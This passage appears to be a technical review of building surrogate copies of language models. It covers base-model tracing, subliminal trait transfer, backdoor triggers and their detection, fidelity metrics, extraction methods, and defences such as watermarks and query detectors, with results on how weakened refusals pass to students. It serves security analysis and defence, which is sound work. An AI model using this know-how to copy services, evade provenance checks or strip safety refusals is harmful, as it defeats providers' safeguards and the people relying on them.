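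A service may run more than one fine-tuned model. As a possible defence, Wang and colleagues trained two adapters to be accurate but give different predictions, and answered each query with one chosen at random. On birds, this lowered the query-selecting surrogate's accuracy by 9.63 points with the same base model and 14.34 points with the different one. An analyst copying such a service would fit one adapter to the behaviour of two, and might mistake the inconsistency for ordinary sampling noise.

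Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where the instruction-tuned Qwen model agreed with the Qwen target about twice as often as Mistral did.

### Finding out which base the target came from

A developer's statement about the base model may be wrong. HyperWrite said its Reflection-70B came from Llama-3.1-70B, but *Origin Tracer* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that it came from the older Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Comparing the weights can settle such a question, although a developer can reorder or rescale a model's weights so that they look unrelated to the base model's without changing its answers.

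Origin Tracer instead compares what the layers do. It gives the suspect model and a candidate base a single token at a time. With only one token to attend to, the attention step reduces to multiplication by W_V W_O, the product of the layer's value and output matrices. The results from the two models then differ by

y − y′ = h(x)(W_V W_O − W′_V W′_O)

where h(x) is the normalised input and the primes mark the suspect's matrices. If the suspect is a LoRA version of the candidate, the difference in brackets has a low rank. The software collects these differences for many tokens and applies singular value decomposition. A sharp drop in the size of the components marks the rank of the change.

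In practice, a layer's output has also passed through its feed-forward matrices. The software therefore searches for the attention result that would produce the observed output, assuming the suspect model still has the base model's feed-forward matrices.

Liang, Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 31 LoRA models built on Llama and Mistral bases of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every estimated rank was within 5 of the expected value. For example, the method estimated a rank of 16 as 19 in one model and a rank of 512 as 517 in another. All 31 estimates pair a model with its true base, so they don't show how often the method would accept a wrong base.

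If the developer adapted the output matrix as well as the value matrix, the estimate was about twice the adapter's rank, because both changes contribute to the product. An estimate of 64 could therefore mean rank 64 on one matrix or rank 32 on both. Liang, Zheng and colleagues also prove that a layer's inputs and outputs determine the product of its value and output matrices, though they claim that this determines the matrices themselves. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, as with B and A.

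An analyst who sees only a model's text output can't use Origin Tracer, because it requires the inputs and outputs of every layer. It also doesn't work if the developer changed the feed-forward matrices, as recent advice on LoRA recommends. Recovering an unknown base model from its fine-tuned versions also requires more than their text output. The method in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) needed the full weights of several LoRA models with a common base.

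An analyst who sees only the target's text output can train one surrogate from each plausible base on the same stored answers, then check which surrogate comes closest to answers held back from training. This takes no extra queries and is a sensible way to choose a base. It is weaker evidence of the target's origin, because a base may give the closest match if it is more capable, or if its developer trained it on text from the same sources as the target's.

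### Traits that pass through unrelated answers

Sharing a base has another effect, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). A model can pick up a trait from another model's answers even when the answers have nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the main procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers.
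2. They discard every response that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining responses, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Student models often answered "cat". *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the original experiments also transferred preferences through code and written reasoning. The transfer mostly failed when teacher and student had different base models.

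Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point. A simplified version of the argument writes the student's weights as θ and the teacher's as θ + Δ, where Δ is small. On a prompt x, the two models' outputs differ by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) contains the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

s = η Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

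where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the prompts. The dot product of s and Δ is η Σ |J(x)Δ|², which is never negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the step does not take the student away from the teacher's weights, and it usually takes it closer. If Δ includes a fondness for cats, some of that can come along with the numbers.

If the two models have different bases, their gradients no longer match and the dot product can have either sign. The argument also assumes small changes and access to the teacher's exact outputs, but an analyst with text-only access sees sampled words. It gives the direction of the step but not its size, so a trait may transfer too weakly to notice.

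Later experiments showed that a shared base helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and control students on numbers from teachers without the preference. The table shows how many of the non-control students preferred the animal more strongly than every control did. The last column gives the median rise in those students' probability of naming the animal, each measured against its matched control.

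| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

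The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so an ordinary surrogate may show less transfer. Transfer between different models was more reliable when students learned from the teacher's token probabilities, which analysts who see only text don't have. It then appeared in 26 of 30 pairs.

Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal lies in how often the teacher used each number. They made new lists by drawing each number independently at those frequencies. These lists still produced 40 to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia but only 5 to 36% in OLMo, so the order and context of the numbers must matter more in OLMo.

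Ordinary prose can also carry traits between model families. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which Draganov and colleagues transferred a trait this way using concise answers, and none of the defences they tried reliably detected the bias. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) notes that follow-up work found faint traces of the transferred preference in the wording, often visible to a careful reader. A surrogate with a different base model might learn a trait from such traces, just as it would learn other features of the target's style.

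### Why low-rank surrogates may pick up more of these traits

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was a side effect of LoRA. In their experiments, it was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues attributed the weak results at low ranks to using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the teacher's preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

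This result depended on the amount of data. With 10,000 lists, models trained at ranks of 32 and above barely acquired the preference, but with 500,000, models acquired it strongly at every rank and under full fine-tuning. At high ranks, repeating the 10,000 lists up to 40 times was less effective than two passes over 25,800 different lists. Full fine-tuning can therefore transmit traits, but it needs far more examples. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning, in a small Pythia model.

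Feng and colleagues suggest that a tightly restricted adapter tends to learn simple changes, and that "prefer cats" is a simple change that happens to explain the numbers. They reported each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so 87% is a possible result rather than a typical one. Most of the traits they tested were simple preferences, and a more complex trait might need a higher rank.

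Whether a trait shows up can depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a rank-32 Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, with Qwen's standard system prompt (the fixed instructions that precede a conversation) in every example. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when given the same system prompt, and in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. An analyst should therefore test a surrogate with the system prompt used in its training as well as with others.

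Because of subliminal learning, a surrogate with the same base model as the target may show a bias that the analyst never asked the target about, which is a reason to test the target for it. But the bias may also have come from the base model or from the training itself. To check, the analyst can collect the unmodified base model's answers to the same prompts and train a second adapter on them with the same settings. If both surrogates show the bias, it probably didn't come from the target. The target may also have traits that neither surrogate shows, because transfer is unreliable even between identical bases.

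### Behaviour that the prompts never trigger

Some behaviour appears only in response to a rare input. A model with a backdoor, which is a hidden rule of this kind, behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does something its owner would not expect. If a fraction p of prompts contain the trigger and the analyst draws n prompts independently, the chance that none contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a trigger found in one prompt in 100,000, the chances of missing it are as follows.

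| Prompts sent | Chance that none contains the trigger |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% |
| 25,000 | 77.9% |
| 100,000 | 36.8% |
| 300,000 | 5.0% |

Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 3/p prompts. At the prices assumed in the earlier cost example, 300,000 answers would cost $2,430. If the backdoor works only half the time, the analyst needs twice as many prompts.

When no prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored target and an otherwise identical clean one return the same data, so any training method will produce the same surrogate from either. Even if one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a set of 300,000 would include it only three times on average, and three unusual answers may have almost no effect on training. The analyst is more likely to notice them by searching the collected answers directly.

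The calculation holds only if triggers sometimes appear in ordinary prompts. A trigger made of eight random lowercase letters is one of about 209 billion possibilities, so p is effectively zero. An analyst who suspects a type of trigger, such as a date or a company name, can raise p by including more examples of it, but only if the suspicion is right.

Subliminal learning may be an exception. Training a backdoor into a model could slightly change its answers to other prompts, and a surrogate built on the same base model might learn the backdoor from those changes without ever seeing the trigger. Feng and colleagues cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who report that subliminal learning can transfer backdoors, but still consider it an open question which complex behaviours can be transferred this way. A surrogate without a backdoor is therefore poor evidence that the target has none.

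If the base model already had a backdoor, a surrogate built on that base has it before the analyst queries the target. The backdoor may also have survived fine-tuning in the target, as other weaknesses of a base model often do.

### Searching for backdoors when the weights are available

Adapters can also be used to examine a model directly. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) consider an auditor who has a model's weights but doesn't have its training data or know the trigger. The auditor attaches adapters to the suspect model itself, so they reveal something about that model, whereas the same adapters on a surrogate would reveal only what the surrogate had learned.

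The method looks for a backdoor that makes an image classifier choose one particular class. For each class, the auditor trains a rank-8 adapter towards it and measures the resulting weight change ΔW at one layer. E = ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ is the size of the change relative to the frozen weights W, and C is the cosine of the angle between ΔW and W, which is higher when the two point in similar directions. Arazzi and Nocera reason that a backdoored model already has a shortcut to the attacker's class, so training towards that class should need only a small change that is well aligned with W. They put E and C on a common scale across the classes, subtract E from C, and suspect the class with the highest score.

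The auditor does this once with a small set of clean images and once with images generated from the model. If both runs identify the same class, the method selects it. Otherwise, it keeps a short list.

Arazzi and Nocera tested the method on four image datasets (handwritten digits, traffic signs and two collections of small photographs) and four architectures. With backdoors planted in 20% of the training images, the method gave the correct class the highest score 86.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the best competing detector and 35.1% for another, Neural Cleanse.

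Weaker backdoors were much harder to find. On one of the photograph collections, the method's selected classes included the right one 96% of the time at a poisoning rate of 20%, but only 42% of the time at 1%. An attack that left the poisoned images' labels correct defeated both runs on three of the four architectures. On 48 clean models, the method raised a false alarm 25% of the time, so an alarm alone doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

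Arazzi and Nocera also used adapters to test whether a batch of images had been part of the training data. They report AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. On the simpler photograph collection, the adapters scored 0.94 to 0.98, while the model's ordinary loss scored 0.97 to 1.00. On the collection with 100 classes, the adapters fell as low as 0.57 while the loss stayed at 1.00. In a further experiment, training images and new images of the same class produced changes of about the same size. This explains the adapters' weaker results, since they detect whether a model was trained on a kind of content rather than on a particular example.

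All of these results come from image classifiers, which have a fixed list of classes that the auditor can try one by one. A language model can output any text, so the auditor would first have to guess what the backdoor makes it output.

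## Measuring how closely the surrogate matches the target

A surrogate can score as well as its target on a test and still be a poor copy, because the two models may fail on different questions. Security analysts want to study the target's failures, so they must measure how closely the surrogate resembles the target separately from how capable it is.

### Capability and fidelity

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, defined the two quantities for classifiers. With S for the surrogate, T for the target and y for the correct answer to x, they are

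capability = Pr[S(x) = y]

fidelity = Pr[S(x) = T(x)]

Jagielski and colleagues call the first "task accuracy". Their general definition of fidelity allows for partly similar answers, but in their experiments they scored each pair of answers only as matching or not matching.

The table shows a target and two surrogates answering ten multiple-choice questions.

| Question | Correct | Target | Surrogate P | Surrogate Q |
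|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | A |
| 2 | D | D | D | B |
| 3 | A | A | A | C |
| 4 | C | C | C | C |
| 5 | A | A | A | A |
| 6 | B | B | B | B |
| 7 | D | D | D | D |
| 8 | A | C | C | A |
| 9 | C | B | B | C |
| 10 | D | A | B | D |

The target and both surrogates each get seven of ten questions right. Surrogate P gives the same answer as the target on nine questions, including two of the target's three mistakes. Surrogate Q matches the target on only four questions and repeats none of its mistakes, so an analyst who used Q to look for the target's weak points would find the wrong ones.

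When the target is right, agreeing with it is the same as being right. Capability and fidelity can therefore differ by no more than the target's error rate, which is 30% here, and they almost coincide when the target is very accurate. On a set of small photographs, Jagielski and colleagues had a target with 95.75% accuracy, and a surrogate trained with 4,000 queries reached 93.29% accuracy and 93.99% fidelity. High fidelity on such an easy test is weak evidence that a surrogate has copied the target's mistakes, so test questions that the target often gets wrong are more informative.

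Fidelity also depends on which inputs the analyst draws. Jagielski and colleagues note that someone who plans to alter inputs should care about agreement on altered inputs rather than ordinary ones. A surrogate has perfect fidelity on every test only if it gives the target's answer to every possible input, which they call functional equivalence. An analyst cannot, in general, establish this by testing. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that return zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, and finding that fraction can take pᵏ queries, where p is the number of values each input can take and k grows with the network's width. With p at 256 and k at 4, this is over 4 billion queries. Even with both sets of weights, checking two networks for equivalence is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

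### How far two copies of the same target differ

Training is partly random, which limits fidelity even for an analyst who knows everything about the target. Jagielski and colleagues trained a small classifier of clothing images ten times on the same labels from a target, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. They measured how often the resulting models agreed.

| Test inputs | Everything random | Same starting values and order as the target |
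|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Images altered to fool the target | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random noise | 60.2% | 65.7% |

The last column is below 100% because GPU arithmetic varies slightly between runs. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the maximum fidelity achievable with the target's full training data and settings. That figure comes from one small classifier that was about 90% accurate, so it isn't a general limit for language models. The fall from 93.4% to 67.1% matters more for security work. Unusual inputs revealed differences that ordinary ones did not, as with the artificial questions that Krishna and colleagues used.

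An analyst can use the agreement between two surrogates to put an upper limit on their fidelity without querying the target again. If both surrogates match the target on a prompt, they also match each other. When they agree on a share a of prompts, their average fidelity is therefore at most (1 + a)/2. For example, two surrogates that agree on 67.1% of altered inputs match the target on at most 83.6% of them, on average. This is a reason to train at least two surrogates on the same answers with different random seeds.

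### What each measure can miss

Agreement rate, the measure in the ten-question example, works for any prompt with a few possible answers. It needs a baseline, because models agree partly by both being right and partly by luck. If two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 49% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 3%, so 52% agreement would not be evidence of copying. The share of the target's mistakes that the surrogate repeats is a more direct test, although a capable target may make too few mistakes to measure it well.

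The agreement rate also doesn't measure how close each model came to a different answer. In the earlier training example, both models' most probable first word was "No", so they would count as fully agreeing even though the KL divergence was about 0.30.

An analyst who sees the target's token probabilities can calculate the KL divergence between the two models, but averaging it over a long answer can hide a large difference at one important token. Suppose the target begins with "No" 90% of the time and "Yes" 10% of the time, and the surrogate does the reverse. The divergence at that token is 1.76. If each of the other 499 tokens has a divergence of 0.01, the average is only 0.0135, even though the two models usually reach opposite decisions.

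BERTScore compares free text. A language model converts every token of both answers into numbers that reflect its meaning in context. The software pairs each token with the most similar token in the other answer, averages the similarities in each direction and combines the two averages into a score called F1. Unrelated English texts still get a high F1, so the rescaled version subtracts their average score, b:

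rescaled score = (F1 − b)/(1 − b)

Identical answers score 1, answers no more alike than unrelated texts score about 0, and negative scores are possible. With b at 0.83, rescaled scores of 0.337 and 0.073 correspond to F1 scores of 0.887 and 0.842, so rescaling makes modest differences easier to see.

BERTScore gives high scores to similar wording, even when a single word changes the meaning. "This code is safe to run" and "This code isn't safe to run" would score as close matches. Liu and colleagues' scores may also have missed the ends of long answers. Their target's answers could run to 1,536 tokens, but their scoring model, RoBERTa-large, can process at most 512 at a time, and standard BERTScore software cuts off the rest.

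People or other language models can judge answers instead. They can recognize that two differently worded answers make the same recommendation, but only if the analyst asks them to check for this. Most studies ask which answer is better, and judges can prefer the surrogate's answer even when it doesn't resemble the target's.

### Style without knowledge

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an early study of ChatGPT copies, showed that quality ratings can be very misleading. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.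 GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

On tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the copies were no more accurate than the models they started from, and sometimes less accurate. In one of the researchers' examples, a copy explains a reinforcement learning method with ChatGPT's confident tone and layout, but gets the content completely wrong. Crowd workers with little time and no expert knowledge can easily miss such errors.

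The same study measured style directly. To make the scores easy to interpret, it also scored the untrained base model and a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt, since ChatGPT's own answers don't match each other perfectly.

| Measure of style | Untrained LLaMA | Copy, 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
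| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The copy covered 97% of the distance between the untrained model and ChatGPT on lists, and 77% on word overlap. Readers need the first column to tell how much of the resemblance came from training, and the last to see that a correlation of 0.62 is close to the best that can be expected rather than mediocre.

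Gudibande and colleagues had more success when they copied one narrow ability. They generated about 6,000 examples in the style of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine, and trained on ChatGPT's answers. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the real questions rose from 20% to 27%, compared with ChatGPT's 31%. Training on the broad mixture instead lowered it from 20% to 15%. The researchers concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning it on answers it lacks the knowledge to support may teach it to guess.

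They acknowledge that they collected data in fairly simple ways and that more advanced methods might do better. Several of the extraction methods described earlier are attempts at more advanced data collection, and Liu and colleagues tested six of them on much stronger base models in their benchmark, MEA-Bench.

### Six extraction methods under the same conditions

Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the target and started every surrogate from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each method, they allowed 1,000 queries and trained a rank-16 adapter on a 16-bit base. They measured capability as the average accuracy on six public tests and fidelity as the average rescaled BERTScore on 3,000 open-ended prompts held out of training. They also measured repetition, the share of four-token sequences in an answer that duplicate an earlier one.

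| Method | Accuracy | BERTScore | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

SeqKD and Model Leeching are a real case of the pattern in the ten-question example. Their accuracy differs by 0.05 percentage points, but SeqKD's answers are far more similar to the target's. This is probably because Model Leeching removes the target's explanations and phrasing before training.

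The averages hide large differences between tests. GAD had the best score on school mathematics (86.05%) and on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to (68.27%), but it got only 35.10% on MMLU, compared with 58.64% for SeqKD. More than half of the four-token sequences in GAD's open-ended answers were repeats. Five of the six tests didn't require the surrogate to write anything. The researchers recorded which listed option it assigned the highest probability, so a model that writes badly can still do well on these tests.

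Some of the smaller gaps are probably noise. With this many test questions, the choice of questions alone gives the average accuracy a standard error of about half a percentage point, so SeqKD, Model Leeching and SODA are tied on accuracy. In a later experiment, Liu and colleagues trained another SeqKD surrogate on unaltered answers with the same pair of models and the same budget. It scored 58.29% on accuracy and 0.374 on BERTScore, compared with 61.10% and 0.337 in the main comparison. The BERTScore gap between these two runs is larger than the differences between SeqKD, SODA and QEDKS, so if it is ordinary variation between runs, the order of those three on BERTScore means little.

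### How much the surrogate owes to its base

Liu and colleagues don't report scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before extraction, so readers can't tell how much any method improved on it. The surrogate and target are both instruction-tuned Llama models from Meta, and would give similar answers to many prompts even without extraction.

The smallest budget roughly substitutes for the missing baseline, the untrained model's scores. With 100 answers in batches of 32, SeqKD made only about three small updates to its adapter, which should have left the model close to where it started. That surrogate scored 60.70% and 0.343. Collecting ten times as many answers changed these figures to 61.10% and 0.337, so the resemblance to the target was almost certainly there before training. This is an inference from a barely trained model, and running the untrained model on the same prompts would test it directly.

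Results from a second pair of models support this reading. In their work on defences, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model that hadn't learned to follow instructions, to imitate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. SeqKD with the same rank and budget gave a BERTScore of −0.019, so its answers were no closer to the target's than unrelated text, yet its accuracy was 57.62%. QEDKS, which trained longer and at a higher learning rate, reached a BERTScore of 0.142 and an accuracy of 63.34%.

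The 2023 finding about style therefore depends on the base model and the amount of training data. LLaMA didn't yet follow instructions, so it had much of ChatGPT's style to learn, and it trained on 150 million tokens. A modern instruction-tuned base already has most of that style, and a thousand answers add little. The older conclusion about knowledge holds up better, since none of the methods in MEA-Bench clearly improved accuracy as the budget grew.

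### More queries, less resemblance

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four of the methods at budgets of 100 and 10,000 queries. Each cell gives accuracy, then BERTScore.

| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70%, 0.343 | 61.10%, 0.337 | 60.54%, 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68%, 0.337 | 61.05%, 0.073 | 56.30%, −0.009 |
| SODA | 60.86%, 0.344 | 61.12%, 0.338 | 61.44%, 0.159 |
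| QEDKS | 59.88%, 0.350 | 59.10%, 0.349 | 57.69%, 0.350 |

More training on bare answers takes the surrogate further from the target's full answers, which explains Model Leeching's fall. SeqKD's fall is surprising because it trains on the same kind of text that the fidelity test compares. Its repetition rose from 0.124 to 0.464 at the same time. A surrogate that fails to end its answers and repeats itself up to the length limit would produce both results, but the benchmark doesn't test this explanation. SODA starts from the SeqKD surrogate, so it probably inherited the same fault.

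The adapter probably didn't run out of capacity. Even if all 10,000 answers had been 1,536 tokens long, they would have contained about 15 million bits by Thinking Machines Lab's estimate, and a rank-16 adapter on this model should hold over 80 million. The training settings are a more plausible cause. Liu and colleagues didn't tune the adapter for each budget or check whether an earlier checkpoint was better. Their result suggests that untuned training runs can lose fidelity as answers are added, but it doesn't establish that extra answers reduce fidelity in general.

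An analyst can catch this kind of failure by checking how long and repetitive the surrogate's answers are while it trains. Accuracy wouldn't have revealed it here, because SeqKD's accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point.

### What defences did to the surrogates

A provider may try to make its answers less useful for training or to make copies traceable. Liu and colleagues tested ten such defences with the Qwen models and 1,000 queries.

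Three of the defences alter the target's answers to make them less useful as training data. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) and defensive output generation (DOGe) change how the target selects words, while Trace Rewriting rewrites each finished answer before the customer sees it. The table again gives accuracy, then BERTScore.

| Defence | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.62%, −0.019 | 63.34%, 0.142 | 57.68%, 0.043 |
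| ADS | 56.79%, −0.044 | 59.83%, −0.074 | 58.26%, 0.041 |
| DOGe | 56.55%, −0.042 | 63.77%, 0.180 | 57.48%, 0.043 |
| Trace Rewriting | 57.28%, −0.024 | 62.56%, 0.090 | 57.09%, 0.037 |

ADS was the only defence that did serious damage, and only to QEDKS. Under DOGe, QEDKS came slightly closer to the target. SeqKD and SODA hardly changed under either defence, but they had copied so little of this target that there wasn't much for a defence to remove, so a stronger surrogate would be a better test.

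These scores compare the surrogate with the undefended target. If a provider alters the answers it sends to every customer, an analyst testing the public service should measure fidelity against the altered answers, because those are what users receive.

Provenance defences hide a statistical pattern in the answers that a model trained on them should reproduce. The three that Liu and colleagues tested changed the surrogates' accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points and their BERTScore by at most 0.034. They also failed to identify copies reliably. One of them, Radioactivity, treats a very low p-value as evidence that a model learned from marked answers. It would have flagged both the QEDKS surrogate trained on marked answers (p = 2.54 × 10⁻⁸) and an otherwise identical surrogate trained on unmarked answers (p = 2.61 × 10⁻⁸).

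In a related experiment with the Llama models, Liu and colleagues reworded the marked answers before training on them. BERTScore dropped from 0.325–0.377 to 0.035–0.173, which shows how much fidelity depends on training with the target's exact words.

Query detectors examine the prompts. Two of the three tested flagged every batch of QEDKS queries, which follow recognisable templates, but at most 5% of SeqKD batches, which came from an ordinary mixture of prompts. The third flagged none of the QEDKS batches and wrongly flagged one of four batches of normal traffic. With only four normal batches, the false-alarm rates are very uncertain. Detection affects the surrogate only if the provider acts on it, but a provider that blocks suspicious accounts could end an authorised study halfway through, which is another reason to agree on the queries in advance.

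The last defence, DuFFin, is the copy-recognition test behind the agreement rates in the earlier comparison of base models. Liu and colleagues compared three extracted surrogates with four models that weren't copies. A randomly chosen copy scored higher than a randomly chosen non-copy only 16.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that one model learned from another.

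### A narrow task with a few possible answers

Fidelity is much easier to achieve and measure when the target performs a single task. *JudgeStealer* copies models that grade other models' answers. It treats the target's grades as correct, so its accuracy scores measure how often the surrogate agrees with the target. Its targets include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and most of its surrogates have between 1 and 2 billion parameters.

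The best result came from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen surrogate of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It agreed with the target on the better of two answers 87.0% of the time and on the order of three answers 71.7% of the time. The paper's summary also reports 73.3% agreement on grades from 1 to 10, but this counts any grade within one point of the target's. The grades matched exactly 54.0% of the time. With GPT-5.4 as the target and a different set of prompts, they matched exactly 38.3% of the time.

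Whether a one-point difference matters depends on how the grade is used. If a company rejects every answer below 7, a surrogate grade of 6 instead of 7 changes the decision. An analyst should also report the score for always giving the target's most common grade, because if the target gives most answers an 8, a surrogate that always gives 8 will match it on most answers.

*JudgeStealer* also shows that fidelity in one format may not carry over to another. On one dataset, with 600 queries, surrogates trained only on individual grades matched the target's exact grade 32.5% of the time and its choice between two answers 17.1% of the time. Choosing at random among the three options (first, second or tie) would match about 33% of the time. Surrogates trained only on comparisons matched the target on 83.2% of comparisons and 2.5% of grades. The target applied similar standards in both formats,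 but the surrogates had learned to answer in one format without learning those standards. An analyst who collects answers in one format should measure fidelity again before testing in another.

Unlike in MEA-Bench, agreement here improved for all three kinds of judgement as the query budget rose from 0.5% to 10% of the pool of examples. Grading has only a few possible outputs, so extra answers can correct the surrogate's standards without also having to train it to write like the target.

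### Rank, precision and size

Every surrogate in MEA-Bench has rank 16, so it can't show whether a higher rank would bring a surrogate closer to its target. *JudgeStealer* also uses a single rank, 8, but it compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on six sizes of Qwen3. The table gives the surrogates' agreement with the target on one of the paper's two datasets.

| Surrogate size | Exact grade, full fine-tuning | Exact grade, LoRA | Comparison, full fine-tuning | Comparison, LoRA |
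|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 34.1% | 30.0% | 80.2% | 80.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 39.7% | 38.3% | 78.1% | 76.9% |
| 4 billion | 44.8% | 43.4% | 88.3% | 87.8% |
| 8 billion | 45.7% | 45.4% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| 14 billion | 45.6% | 49.9% | 87.0% | 88.6% |
| 32 billion | 47.0% | 49.8% | 90.7% | 90.4% |

Model size affected exact agreement far more than the training method did. Increasing the model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters raised LoRA's exact agreement by about 20 percentage points, while LoRA and full fine-tuning were never more than about 4 points apart. LoRA did slightly worse than full fine-tuning up to 8 billion parameters and better above that, and the second dataset shows the same pattern for exact grades. One possible reason for the reversal is that the researchers used a single learning rate for full fine-tuning at every size, which may not have suited the largest models.

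The LoRA surrogates used adapters only on the attention matrices and, by default, a base model loaded in 4 bits. The comparison therefore changes rank and precision together, and their effects could cancel out. Even so, the small gaps are encouraging for analysts who can train only a low-rank adapter on a quantised base, at least when the target's behaviour consists of choosing a grade. They don't show that the same adapter would reproduce long answers or behaviour on unusual prompts.

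An analyst can test the effect of rank without buying more training data, because every run can use the same stored answers from the target. A reasonable design would train surrogates at ranks 4, 16 and 64, with three random seeds each, and tune the learning rate separately for each rank. It would score every surrogate, and the base model before fine-tuning, on the same held-out prompts. These should include some of the unusual prompts that the security test will use, scored separately from the ordinary ones. If surrogates of different ranks differ no more than surrogates of the same rank with different seeds, there is no evidence that rank is limiting fidelity. Detecting a small effect requires a large test set, because even with 1,000 held-out prompts and 70% agreement, the margin of error on a single surrogate's fidelity is almost 3 percentage points either way.

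## Whether refusals and other safety behaviour carry over

A surrogate can match its target on ordinary questions and still answer requests that the target refuses. It can learn safety behaviour that appears in ordinary answers, such as a warning about a drug's side effects, just as it learns style. But a target has little reason to refuse harmless prompts, so if the analyst sends only those, the training data will contain few if any refusals to imitate. The surrogate's response to a harmful request then depends mostly on what its base model refused and how much of that behaviour survived training.

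### How much gets through ordinary answers

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained a Qwen and a Gemma model to refuse requests containing a particular set of common words. These models, used as teachers, refused at least 99% of such requests. Students trained on the teachers' written answers to ordinary prompts refused at most 3%. Students trained on the teachers' token probabilities, which also show how close a teacher came to refusing, refused 19 to 85.5%. Refusals of dangerous requests may transfer more easily than this artificial rule, because an instruction-tuned base model already recognises many dangerous requests.

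König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, studied ordinary refusals. They weakened the refusals of two chat models, the teachers, by altering their internal states. They then trained rank-16 QLoRA students, which had the same starting weights as their teachers, on the altered models' answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. The table shows how often each model gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4.1.

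| Teacher's refusals | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Partly weakened | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Most weakened | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

In the last row, the Qwen teacher's rate is 88 points higher than the unaltered teacher's, and its student's rate is 54 points higher than that of the unaltered teacher's student. About 61% of the change therefore carried over to the student, compared with 32% for Llama. The Llama figure is less reliable because 19% of that teacher's answers were garbled. Subliminal learning can pass on weakened refusals as well as simple preferences. König and colleagues didn't test whether it also passes on unusually strong refusals.

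### How harmless training weakens refusals

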